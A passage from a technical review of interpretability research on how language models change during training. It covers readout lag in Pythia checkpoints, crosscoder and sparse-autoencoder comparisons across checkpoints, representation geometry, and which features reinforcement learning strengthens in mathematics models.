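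Ravulapalli and Chadha tested directly whether Pythia-1.4B loses information between its final hidden state and its output. The model read six word pairs such as "lock: balance", then some distracting text, and had to recall the partner of one word. They trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits of 25 candidate answers, and compared them on prompts that the model got wrong. At the last checkpoint, the hidden-state decoder did no better than the logit decoder. However, both decoders had only 20 training examples per answer, and their accuracies were 14% and 18%, close to the 17% expected from picking one of the six partners at random. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the output layer loses information.

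### What a swapped readout can establish

At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own readout got 80.0% of the simple agreement prompts right. The final checkpoint's readout, applied to the same hidden states, got 92.5% right. Taken at face value, these results mean that the hidden states already contained information that the model only later learned to use in its output.

A swap between two checkpoints could fail simply because they use different coordinates, since training might rotate the hidden states and the readout together without changing any logits. To account for this, He and colleagues used the standard method of orthogonal Procrustes alignment to find the rotation or reflection that brings all the rows of the final readout as close as possible to those of the step-1,000 readout. With the rotated readout, accuracy fell to 56.6%, below the model's own score. When they matched only the overall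 scale of the readouts, or the lengths of their rows, almost all of the gain remained.

A rotation preserves every angle between rows, so the gain must depend on how the final readout as a whole is oriented relative to the early states. But training may have improved the readout by changing that orientation. In the two-dimensional example, the improvement came from turning *d* from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and an alignment that turned it back would erase a real gain. The raw result may therefore reflect a better readout or a chance fit between coordinate systems, and we can't use the alignment to distinguish them.

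Another of their experiments slightly favours the first explanation. They found eight directions that account for most of the agreement margin in an approximation of the final readout, and removed them from the step-1,000 states. Accuracy under the step-1,000 readout fell from 78.1% to 50.0% on the prompts in this test. The early readout evidently already used some of the same directions as the final one, which makes a purely accidental fit less likely.

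The result of swapping readouts between checkpoints also depends on how each checkpoint divides scale between the readout and the normalisation step just before it. That step multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned number, and the readout then multiplies it by a weight. If these are 2 and 3 in one checkpoint and 4 and 1.5 in the other, both multiply the coordinate by 6 and work identically. But combining the 2 from the first with the 1.5 from the second gives 3. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found a related problem when researchers apply a model's readout to its intermediate layers. The results systematically favour some tokens over others.

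Evidence from ordinary text is stronger in one respect, because it covers every token rather than just two answers. He and colleagues had Pythia-1B predict about 173,000 tokens of Wikipedia in nine languages. For hidden states from step 256, replacing that step's readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats, multiplying the typical probability of the correct token by about 4.5. For step-512 states, the gain was 0.15 nats. In a smaller sample, mostly English and Russian, a later readout still worked best for these early states after alignment.

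The large average gain is a poor guide to English, which made up only 2.3% of the test but about 97% of Pythia's training text. The best readout improved English predictions by just 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout made the step-256 predictions worse. Seven languages written in neither the Latin nor the Cyrillic script supplied 97% of the average gain. One plausible reason is that their tokens were rarer in training, so their rows in the output layer had received fewer useful updates. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) reports that the vectors of common words settle sooner than those of rare ones, which fits this explanation. The lag may therefore be much longer for rare tokens than for the words in a typical English test.

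### When the readout changes most

To find out when the readout itself develops, He and colleagues described its rows for all tokens at 32 checkpoints with a single set of features. They used weights, whereas most such studies use activations. They then combined six measures of how much the features change from one checkpoint to the next. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. When they varied the settings and random seeds, 20 of 21 fits gave the same window. A simpler measure, the movement of the readout's main directions, peaked slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512.

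The rows also became organised by meaning around this time. In Pythia-160M, probes could sort tokens into all 35 categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000. Other work also found that the output side moves early. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared the readout with the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. By step 50,000 in OLMo-7B, average cosine similarity to the starting values, where 1 means no change of direction, had fallen to about 0.38 for the readout and 0.75 for the input embeddings.

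The precise window has less support outside Pythia. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (1% to 3% of the way through the main pretraining stage), but the peak didn't stand out clearly from the results of randomly shifting the six measures in time (*p* = 0.12). OLMo-2's readout also grew more gradually.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

These observations show that the readout changes early, but not whether the speed of that change determines when the outputs catch up. To test this, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of normal, normal, or four times normal.

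These models were too small and too briefly trained for most tasks, so the researchers used a coarser measure. They divided tokens into four classes by frequency and compared a probe's accuracy at predicting the next token's class with the accuracy of the model's own top prediction.

| Readout learning rate | Step at which the median feature peaked | Gap closed by step | Loss at step 128, relative to the normal run | Final loss |
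|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | +0.88 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 0 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | 1,024 | −1.20 | 3.369 |

When the readout was faster, it developed earlier, and the early gap between probe and output was smaller. Swapping readouts between checkpoints gave consistent results. In the slowest run, the step-512 readout improved predictions from the step-256 states by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after rotation. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best. This is the most direct evidence that a slow readout can delay what a model expresses, because the researchers controlled the readout's speed themselves.

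The experiment doesn't completely isolate the readout. Corrections to the hidden states pass through it during training, so changing its learning rate also changes the states. Each condition had only one run. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. From step 2,048, the models' own predictions were more accurate than the probe's, so the probe isn't a true ceiling.

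A fourth run halved the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak. The features peaked at the same checkpoint as in the normal run, though the early gap was somewhat smaller. Because the saved checkpoints were mostly at powers of two, a modest shift could have gone unnoticed. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) removed the warm-up entirely, and its measure of the readout's alignment peaked earlier.

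The final losses of all four runs were within 0.06 nats of each other, a difference He and colleagues describe as little effect. This spread is small compared with the early differences but not obviously negligible. In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), improving only the readout's optimiser lowered the loss of a model with about a billion parameters by 0.03 nats, which the paper reports as an improvement. The 31M runs also stopped while the learning rate was still almost at its peak, so their final losses may not predict how complete runs would have ranked.

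### Gaps that remain after early training

From about step 1,000, the best readout for a Pythia-1B hidden state usually came from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one. On simple agreement, the gap between probe and output closed completely. A lagging readout is therefore a poor explanation for gains late in pretraining or after it, such as those from mid-training and reinforcement learning discussed earlier.

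Some gaps persisted. At the end of Pythia-6.9B's training, the probe was fully accurate on prompts like "The author that admires the senators", while the model preferred the right verb on only 75% of them. The best readout from an earlier checkpoint raised this to just 79%. On number comparisons, the model was near chance and the probe was almost perfect, but a probe on the untrained network already scored 86% to 89%. The probe had probably learned which numbers tend to be larger, so this gap is weak evidence that the model had compared the numbers.

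Ravulapalli and Chadha found that an intervention could partly close the gap between hidden states and output late in training. At Pythia-1.4B's last checkpoint, whenever a probe decoded a different answer from the model's own, they pushed an intermediate hidden state towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy on the paired-word task from 32% to 75%. At step 8,000, the same method slightly lowered accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%. The method was not given the correct answer, so the late result is good evidence that the model encoded information it failed to use. The early result is harder to interpret because the probe chose worse targets at that point. When the researchers supplied the correct target instead, the push repaired 239 of 298 errors at step 8,000.

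All the agreement results also test only which of two given answers a model prefers. Pythia-6.9B preferred the correct verb in 75% of the sentences with a clause, but that verb was never its most probable next token. The point in training when a model begins to prefer "likes" to "like" may be far from the point when it would write either.

### Dating abilities and comparing short runs

If a model's outputs first succeed at a task in roughly the first 1% of training, its hidden states encoded what the task requires by then, and possibly earlier. A delay of a few hundred steps matters more in this period than for an ability that appears halfway through pretraining, where it would hardly change the date. Researchers often date developmental changes this early, such as the formation of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern), which occurs about 1% to 2% of the way through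 training in large models. Continuous scores have the same problem because they also pass through the readout. He et al. recommend reporting native expression together with a probe, the probe's accuracy on the untrained network, and a set of readout swaps on the same states.

A lagging readout is more likely to distort comparisons of training recipes, because developers often choose between recipes using short runs. At step 128, the 31M model with the fast readout was ahead of the normal one by 1.20 nats, but by the end of training it was ahead by only 0.01. A developer who stopped early would have seen a large advantage, almost all of which would have disappeared with more training. Real recipes can also differ in how fast the readout learns, since developers sometimes tune its learning rate separately, as in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026).

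Unfinished runs can also mislead for other reasons. In *ArchSpace*, the recipe that ranked first before the learning rate began to fall ranked last at the end of training, and the recipe that finished first had been eighth. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a longer run did worse than models whose full training run was that length. Some choices are safer to judge early. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found that, for models with 100 million parameters, the ranking of warm-up lengths mostly stayed the same after the learning rate fell.

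He and colleagues suggest ranking early checkpoints by probes or swapped readouts and checking whether the ranking matches the final one. Nobody has yet shown that it does. A probe would remove the early advantage of a fast readout, but it would count in full information that the finished model might never use, as on the relative-clause sentences.

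## Tracking individual features through training

A linear probe can find only the concepts that a researcher thinks to label, but sparse autoencoders need no labels. They learn a large dictionary of directions that recur in a model's activations, and many of these directions, called features, match recognisable concepts. He et al. applied the idea to the readout's weights, but most studies apply it to hidden states. Researchers can follow the same features across checkpoints to look for concepts that training added and for old ones that the model came to use differently.

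### From hidden states to a dictionary

A hidden state with 1,536 numbers can carry information about far more than 1,536 concepts, because only a few of them matter for any one token and their directions can overlap. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo it by describing each hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list. One common type computes

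*z* = TopK(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

The first line turns the state into a list of feature activations, *z*, and sets all but the *k* largest to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is one feature's direction, and the second line rebuilds the state by adding these directions, weighted by their activations. Training makes the rebuilt state *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose hidden states have 1,536 numbers. To name a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most.

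Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint makes the features hard to compare. Their order is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 500 in another. The dictionaries may also divide up the same concepts differently. For example, one might have a single feature for plural nouns, while another has separate features for plural nouns that name people and those that name things. When Du and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse dictionary on the same activations, the best matches between the dictionaries' most amplified directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. If dictionaries differ this much on identical data, the lack of a match at an earlier checkpoint is weak evidence that training created a feature.

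### One dictionary for two checkpoints

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a solution, which they presented as preliminary work. A crosscoder reads the hidden states of several models or checkpoints for the same text and describes them all with one list of activations, *f*. Each checkpoint *c* has its own decoder, so a feature can have a different direction and length in each:

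*f* = ReLU(Σ_c *W*_enc^c *x*_c + *b*_enc)

*x̂*_c = *W*_dec^c *f* + *b*_dec^c.

ReLU sets negative values to zero. If *d*ᵢ is the column of a decoder that belongs to feature *i*, its length shows how strongly the feature contributes to that checkpoint's state. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

relative norm = ‖*d*ᵢ(later)‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ(earlier)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(later)‖).

| Length at earlier checkpoint | Length at later checkpoint | Relative norm | Usual reading |
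|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | Only the earlier checkpoint has the feature |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Both share it |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | It belongs mostly to the later checkpoint |

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B using a crosscoder with 16,384 features. Most features fell into the three groups in the table: those specific to the base model, those specific to the chat model, and those shared by both.

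Some of the apparently exclusive features may be artefacts of how crosscoders learn. The original training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, equal to each feature's activation multiplied by the sum of its decoder lengths. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, explains that this choice encourages exclusive features. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2.0 to the later checkpoint's state and 0.4 to the earlier one's, so its relative norm should be 0.83. If the penalty has a weight of 0.8, rebuilding the earlier vector with length *u* costs

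(0.4 − *u*)² + 0.8*u*,

which is smallest at *u* = 0. The same calculation gives 1.6 for the later checkpoint. The relative norm is then 1.0, and an old but weak concept looks new. Researchers call this complete shrinkage.

The other known error is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in the two models. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is the same either way. One shared feature with activation 1 and two decoders of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and two exclusive features have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A researcher would see one concept disappear and another emerge, although the concept hadn't changed.

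*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active across a batch of examples. Two exclusive features use up twice as much of this limit as one shared feature, so training favors sharing. Researchers can also use latent scaling to estimate how strongly a supposedly exclusive feature is present in the other model.

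In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues used both precautions to compare Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model, with a copy trained further on human preferences. A crosscoder trained on the two models found no features unique to either. The researchers suggest that the extra training may have changed surface preferences without adding fundamentally new representations. They then compared each model with the pretrained one in a separate crosscoder, found 113 features unique to the instruction-tuned model and 92 unique to the copy, and sorted them by topic. They report that safety features increased by 32.8%, but the published shares, 16.07% and 21.35%, match 18 features out of 112 and 19 out of 89, a difference of one feature. This second comparison also brings back the matching problem that crosscoders were meant to solve, because the counts come from two separate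 dictionaries.

### Grammar features during pretraining

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. They tested Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each, using 16,384 features in the middle layer. They chose checkpoints around large changes in accuracy or activations. Pythia's accuracy rose from chance, about 50%, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion.

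A feature can exist without affecting the answer, so they also estimated each feature's indirect effect. For a sentence with a correct and a wrong next token, let

*m* = log *p*(wrong) − log *p*(correct).

The indirect effect is the increase in *m* when the feature's activation is set to zero. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, *m* is −1.10. If both have a probability of 0.4 without the feature, *m* rises to 0, so the feature has an indirect effect of 1.10 in favour of the right verb. To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its sizes at all checkpoints. The table gives these shares for some of Pythia's features.

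| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early model relied on particular words and endings, while the later one relied more on general classes. This may also explain why He and colleagues could decode grammatical number so early. Their probe already succeeded at step 512 of Pythia's training, and one billion tokens corresponds to about step 500. A linear probe can add up many detectors for individual words, so it can succeed even if the model has no single concept of "plural".

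New features also kept appearing after Pythia's accuracy had levelled off. Representations can become more general while accuracy hardly changes, as happened in BLOOM, a multilingual model. At 6 billion tokens, many of BLOOM's features were limited to one language, including one for main verbs in English. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, accuracy hardly changed, but languages written in the Latin script came to share many more of their ten most important features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from simple features such as punctuation.

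The shares are limited evidence of when a concept formed, because a middle-layer feature affects the answer only through the layers after it, and its effect can grow because those layers learned to use it. Bayazit and colleagues prefer the effect measure to the relative norm for finding the features that matter to a task, but using both would be more informative.

| Relative decoder norm | Where the feature affects answers | Simplest explanation |
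|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Mostly the later checkpoint | Later layers learned to use an existing feature |
| Near 1 | Mostly the later checkpoint | The feature is new or much stronger |
| Near 1 | Neither checkpoint | The feature is new but irrelevant to this task |

Shrinkage could still distort both measures. If the crosscoder wrongly gives a feature zero length at the earlier checkpoint, setting its activation to zero changes nothing there, so its estimated effect is also zero. The loss that Bayazit and colleagues describe includes the penalty that causes shrinkage. They also estimated effects from gradients instead of removing each feature. Such estimates usually agree well with real removal but don't guarantee a causal effect. They also found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret, which may exaggerate the shift towards tidy grammatical classes.

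Two or three checkpoints show only roughly when a feature appeared. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) extends the method to a series of pretraining snapshots. With enough snapshots, researchers can plot each feature's decoder lengths as a learning curve and compare it with the model's score.

### The overall shape of the hidden states

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, measured how many directions the hidden states use, without trying to identify what the directions mean. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the states' variance along the *i*-th main direction, the effective rank is

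RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank falls to 1.18. A second measure, αReQ, describes how quickly the variances fall when the directions are ordered from most variance to least.

In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the loss fell steadily during pretraining while the effective rank went through three phases. The rank first dropped as the learning rate warmed up, then grew two- or threefold in what the researchers call the entropy-seeking phase. In the compression-seeking phase that followed, variance became concentrated in fewer directions. The researchers reproduced all three phases in a small linear model, but only when some tokens were more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were tokens.

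The phases coincided with different gains. In Pythia models, the match between a model's predictions and the frequencies of phrases in its training text peaked near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mainly during compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a test of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases. The researchers also followed an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences raised its effective rank, and reinforcement learning lowered it. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than before on a mathematics competition when given 16 tries per problem, but lower when given 256, which is the same pattern at issue in the pass@k dispute.

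Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so compression does not show that a model has formed better concepts. Effective rank stays the same if a model replaces one concept with another of equal variance. They also measured effective rank on web text, so its fall during reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the hidden states of a model that is solving a problem.

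In one of their tests, they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, and Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. Removing the top directions had little effect. A direction can therefore be important even if it accounts for little of the variance, and a dictionary trained to reconstruct most of the variance may leave out such a direction.

### Formatting features in reinforcement learning

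Du and colleagues solved the matching problem differently. They trained one ordinary sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from the starting model and all its reinforcement learning checkpoints, then froze it. A feature then has the same direction at every checkpoint, and its drift is

Δ = mean activation at the last checkpoint − mean activation at the first.

In the main run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on mathematics for 600 steps. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and inside the required tags or box. About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was larger near the output than in earlier layers. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new solution steps. The features that weakened were active on the people, objects and units in a problem, and on connecting text. About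 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

To test whether these features caused the gain, the researchers added the strengthened directions to the starting model's hidden states at layer 27 of 28. They scored answers both strictly, requiring the right format, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the right format |
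|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model with added features | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

According to the abstract, steering recovered about 80% of the gain, but in these results the steered model scored slightly higher than the trained model on every measure. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so lenient accuracy rose by only four problems after training and seven with steering, too few to show that the model got better at mathematics. The strict score rose mostly because the model formatted more of its answers as required. This is good evidence that easier access to existing concepts explains most of the gain in this run, since steering did not change the model's weights.

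Longer training gave a clearer gain in mathematics, where lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Before these steps, the model used the right format in only 10.8% of answers, close to the untrained model's 9.2%, so the gain probably reflects the whole training and not just its later part.

Du and colleagues also looked for problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token but solved after reinforcement learning. With 64 samples per problem, the original model solved all 29. Its single-sample accuracy on them was 23.5%, so they were not especially hard for it, and the test provides little evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

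They also tried few-shot prompting, which, like steering, does not change the weights. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the 76.0% reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, which reached 61.4%. The source of the remaining gain is unclear.

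### A reasoning component that could not be transplanted

To find features involved in the mathematics itself, Du and colleagues selected a small set that met four criteria, including high activation in the untrained model's rare correct solutions. When they removed this set from the trained model, lenient accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. Across the paper's tests, removing the mathematical features lowered GSM8K accuracy by 12 to 37 points, while scores on logic and general knowledge changed little or not at all.

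Adding the reasoning features to the untrained model raised accuracy by at most about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote a solution, but faded in the untrained model. The researchers conclude that reasoning depends on a computation that the model has to sustain, and that a fixed vector cannot supply it.

The model already had these features before reinforcement learning, because the selection criteria required them to be active in the untrained model's correct solutions. The set could therefore hardly include anything entirely new. The untrained model may have lacked control over when to use the features. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that forcing a model to write "Wait" in the wrong places made it perform worse. The layer may also matter. A vector added at layer 27 of 28 can easily influence whether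 the next token is a line break, but almost no layers remain for further arithmetic.

The dictionary also covers only part of what the model computes. It left about 52% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, rising to 54% by the end of training. This small rise is evidence against a large new component outside the dictionary, but Li and colleagues' result shows why a small one could still matter. The researchers collected activations for the dictionary and the main drift measurements at the last token of the problem, before the model began to write. *Reasoning as State Transition* found that a probe at this point could barely distinguish models whose written solutions differed greatly. Measurements taken there could easily miss features that form only halfway through a solution. The researchers also describe a synthetic benchmark for detecting genuinely new features but give no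 results from it.

### Thirteen features that rise from near zero

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method but reaches a more ambitious conclusion, that training constructed reasoning behaviours the base model did not have. The researchers followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 58 steps of reinforcement learning. They trained a temporal sparse autoencoder, which also takes account of the order of tokens, on the final checkpoint's activations at layer 16, then froze it and applied it to 29 checkpoints. They report 13 features that started near zero and rose steadily.

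What started near zero was a statistic called ReasonScore, which is different from the features' activation. It is

share of activation on reasoning words × *H*^α − share of activation on other words,

where *H* measures how evenly the feature responds to different groups of reasoning words. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.2% of all activation on reasoning words and 0.2% on other words, and *H* is 1. Its score is zero even though it is active. If its share on reasoning words doubles, its score rises from zero to 0.2 percentage points, but the feature itself is not new. The first checkpoint also came after two steps of reinforcement learning, so the curves do not include the base model.

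The disagreement with Du and colleagues may be smaller than the two conclusions imply, judging by the text that activates the features. One feature responds to "The final answer is" followed by a boxed answer, formatting that steering could produce without training. Another responds to "we can write" before an equation, and a third to words such as "using" and "start". A fourth responds to the openings of solution steps, such as "Determine the angles". These could reflect better planning, or the trained model may just write the phrases more often, and a rising score is consistent with either explanation.

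The study's comparison by problem difficulty is another reason not to equate new features with better reasoning. The researchers trained separate copies of the base model on problems that were easy, medium or hard for it, judged by its success in eight tries. They counted features whose ReasonScore rose strongly in one copy but not in the others.

| Training problems | Features specific to that training | Average score on five mathematics tests |
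|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 30.9 |
| Easy | 5 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1 |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9 |

Training on hard problems produced by far the most new features but almost no improvement. Some of the features it strengthened responded to the letters labeling points in geometry problems or to subscripts in formulas. Rewards on hard problems also sometimes went to answers that were right by accident or came with no working, so training may have reinforced these habits.

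They tried to use the reasoning features to improve training. They gave more weight to tokens that changed the features, and they rewarded the features' activation when every attempt at a problem earned the same reward. The average score was 38.4, compared with 36.7 for ordinary training on all the data, but two more correct answers on AIME 2024 account for 1.3 of the 1.7 points. Even a larger gain wouldn't show that the features were new, only that they are useful for training.

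### Tests that could separate the explanations

The two studies of reinforcement learning used different layers, training runs and measures, so their results can both be correct. Du and colleagues' steering result is the best causal evidence in either study, and it suggests that the early gain in correctly formatted answers came from easier access to existing concepts. There is no comparable evidence that the 13 features are new concepts. Neither study establishes what happens in long training runs or on problems that the base model almost never solves.

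Several further experiments would help to tell a better concept from more frequent use of an old one.

| Experiment | If the concept improved | If access improved |
|---|---|---|
| Run both checkpoints on the same written solutions | The later feature distinguishes relevant from irrelevant cases more accurately | The feature responds alike, and differs only when each checkpoint writes its own solution |
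| Remove the feature from the earlier checkpoint | Its occasional successes continue | Its occasional successes become rarer |
| Amplify the earlier checkpoint's own activations of the feature | Little improvement | Performance approaches the later checkpoint's |
| Copy the later checkpoint's activations into the earlier one | More improvement than from amplifying its own | About the same improvement as from amplifying its own |

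The last two experiments are most useful together. Amplification strengthens the earlier checkpoint's own signal without adding information, as overprompting did in Park and colleagues' image models. Copying also adds information that the later checkpoint has computed about the problem. If only copying helps, the earlier checkpoint probably computed the wrong values for the feature, which amplification could not correct.

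A failed transplant needs a control before it counts as evidence that the earlier checkpoint is missing something. Researchers could remove the feature from the later checkpoint, then restore it with the same method that failed in the earlier one. If the later checkpoint doesn't recover, the method doesn't work. Researchers could also look for directions that a fixed dictionary missed by training a second dictionary on the part of the later checkpoint's hidden states that the first failed to reconstruct. A feature from this second dictionary would be a good candidate for a new concept if removing it made the later checkpoint worse at the task and latent scaling found no trace of it in the earlier checkpoint.
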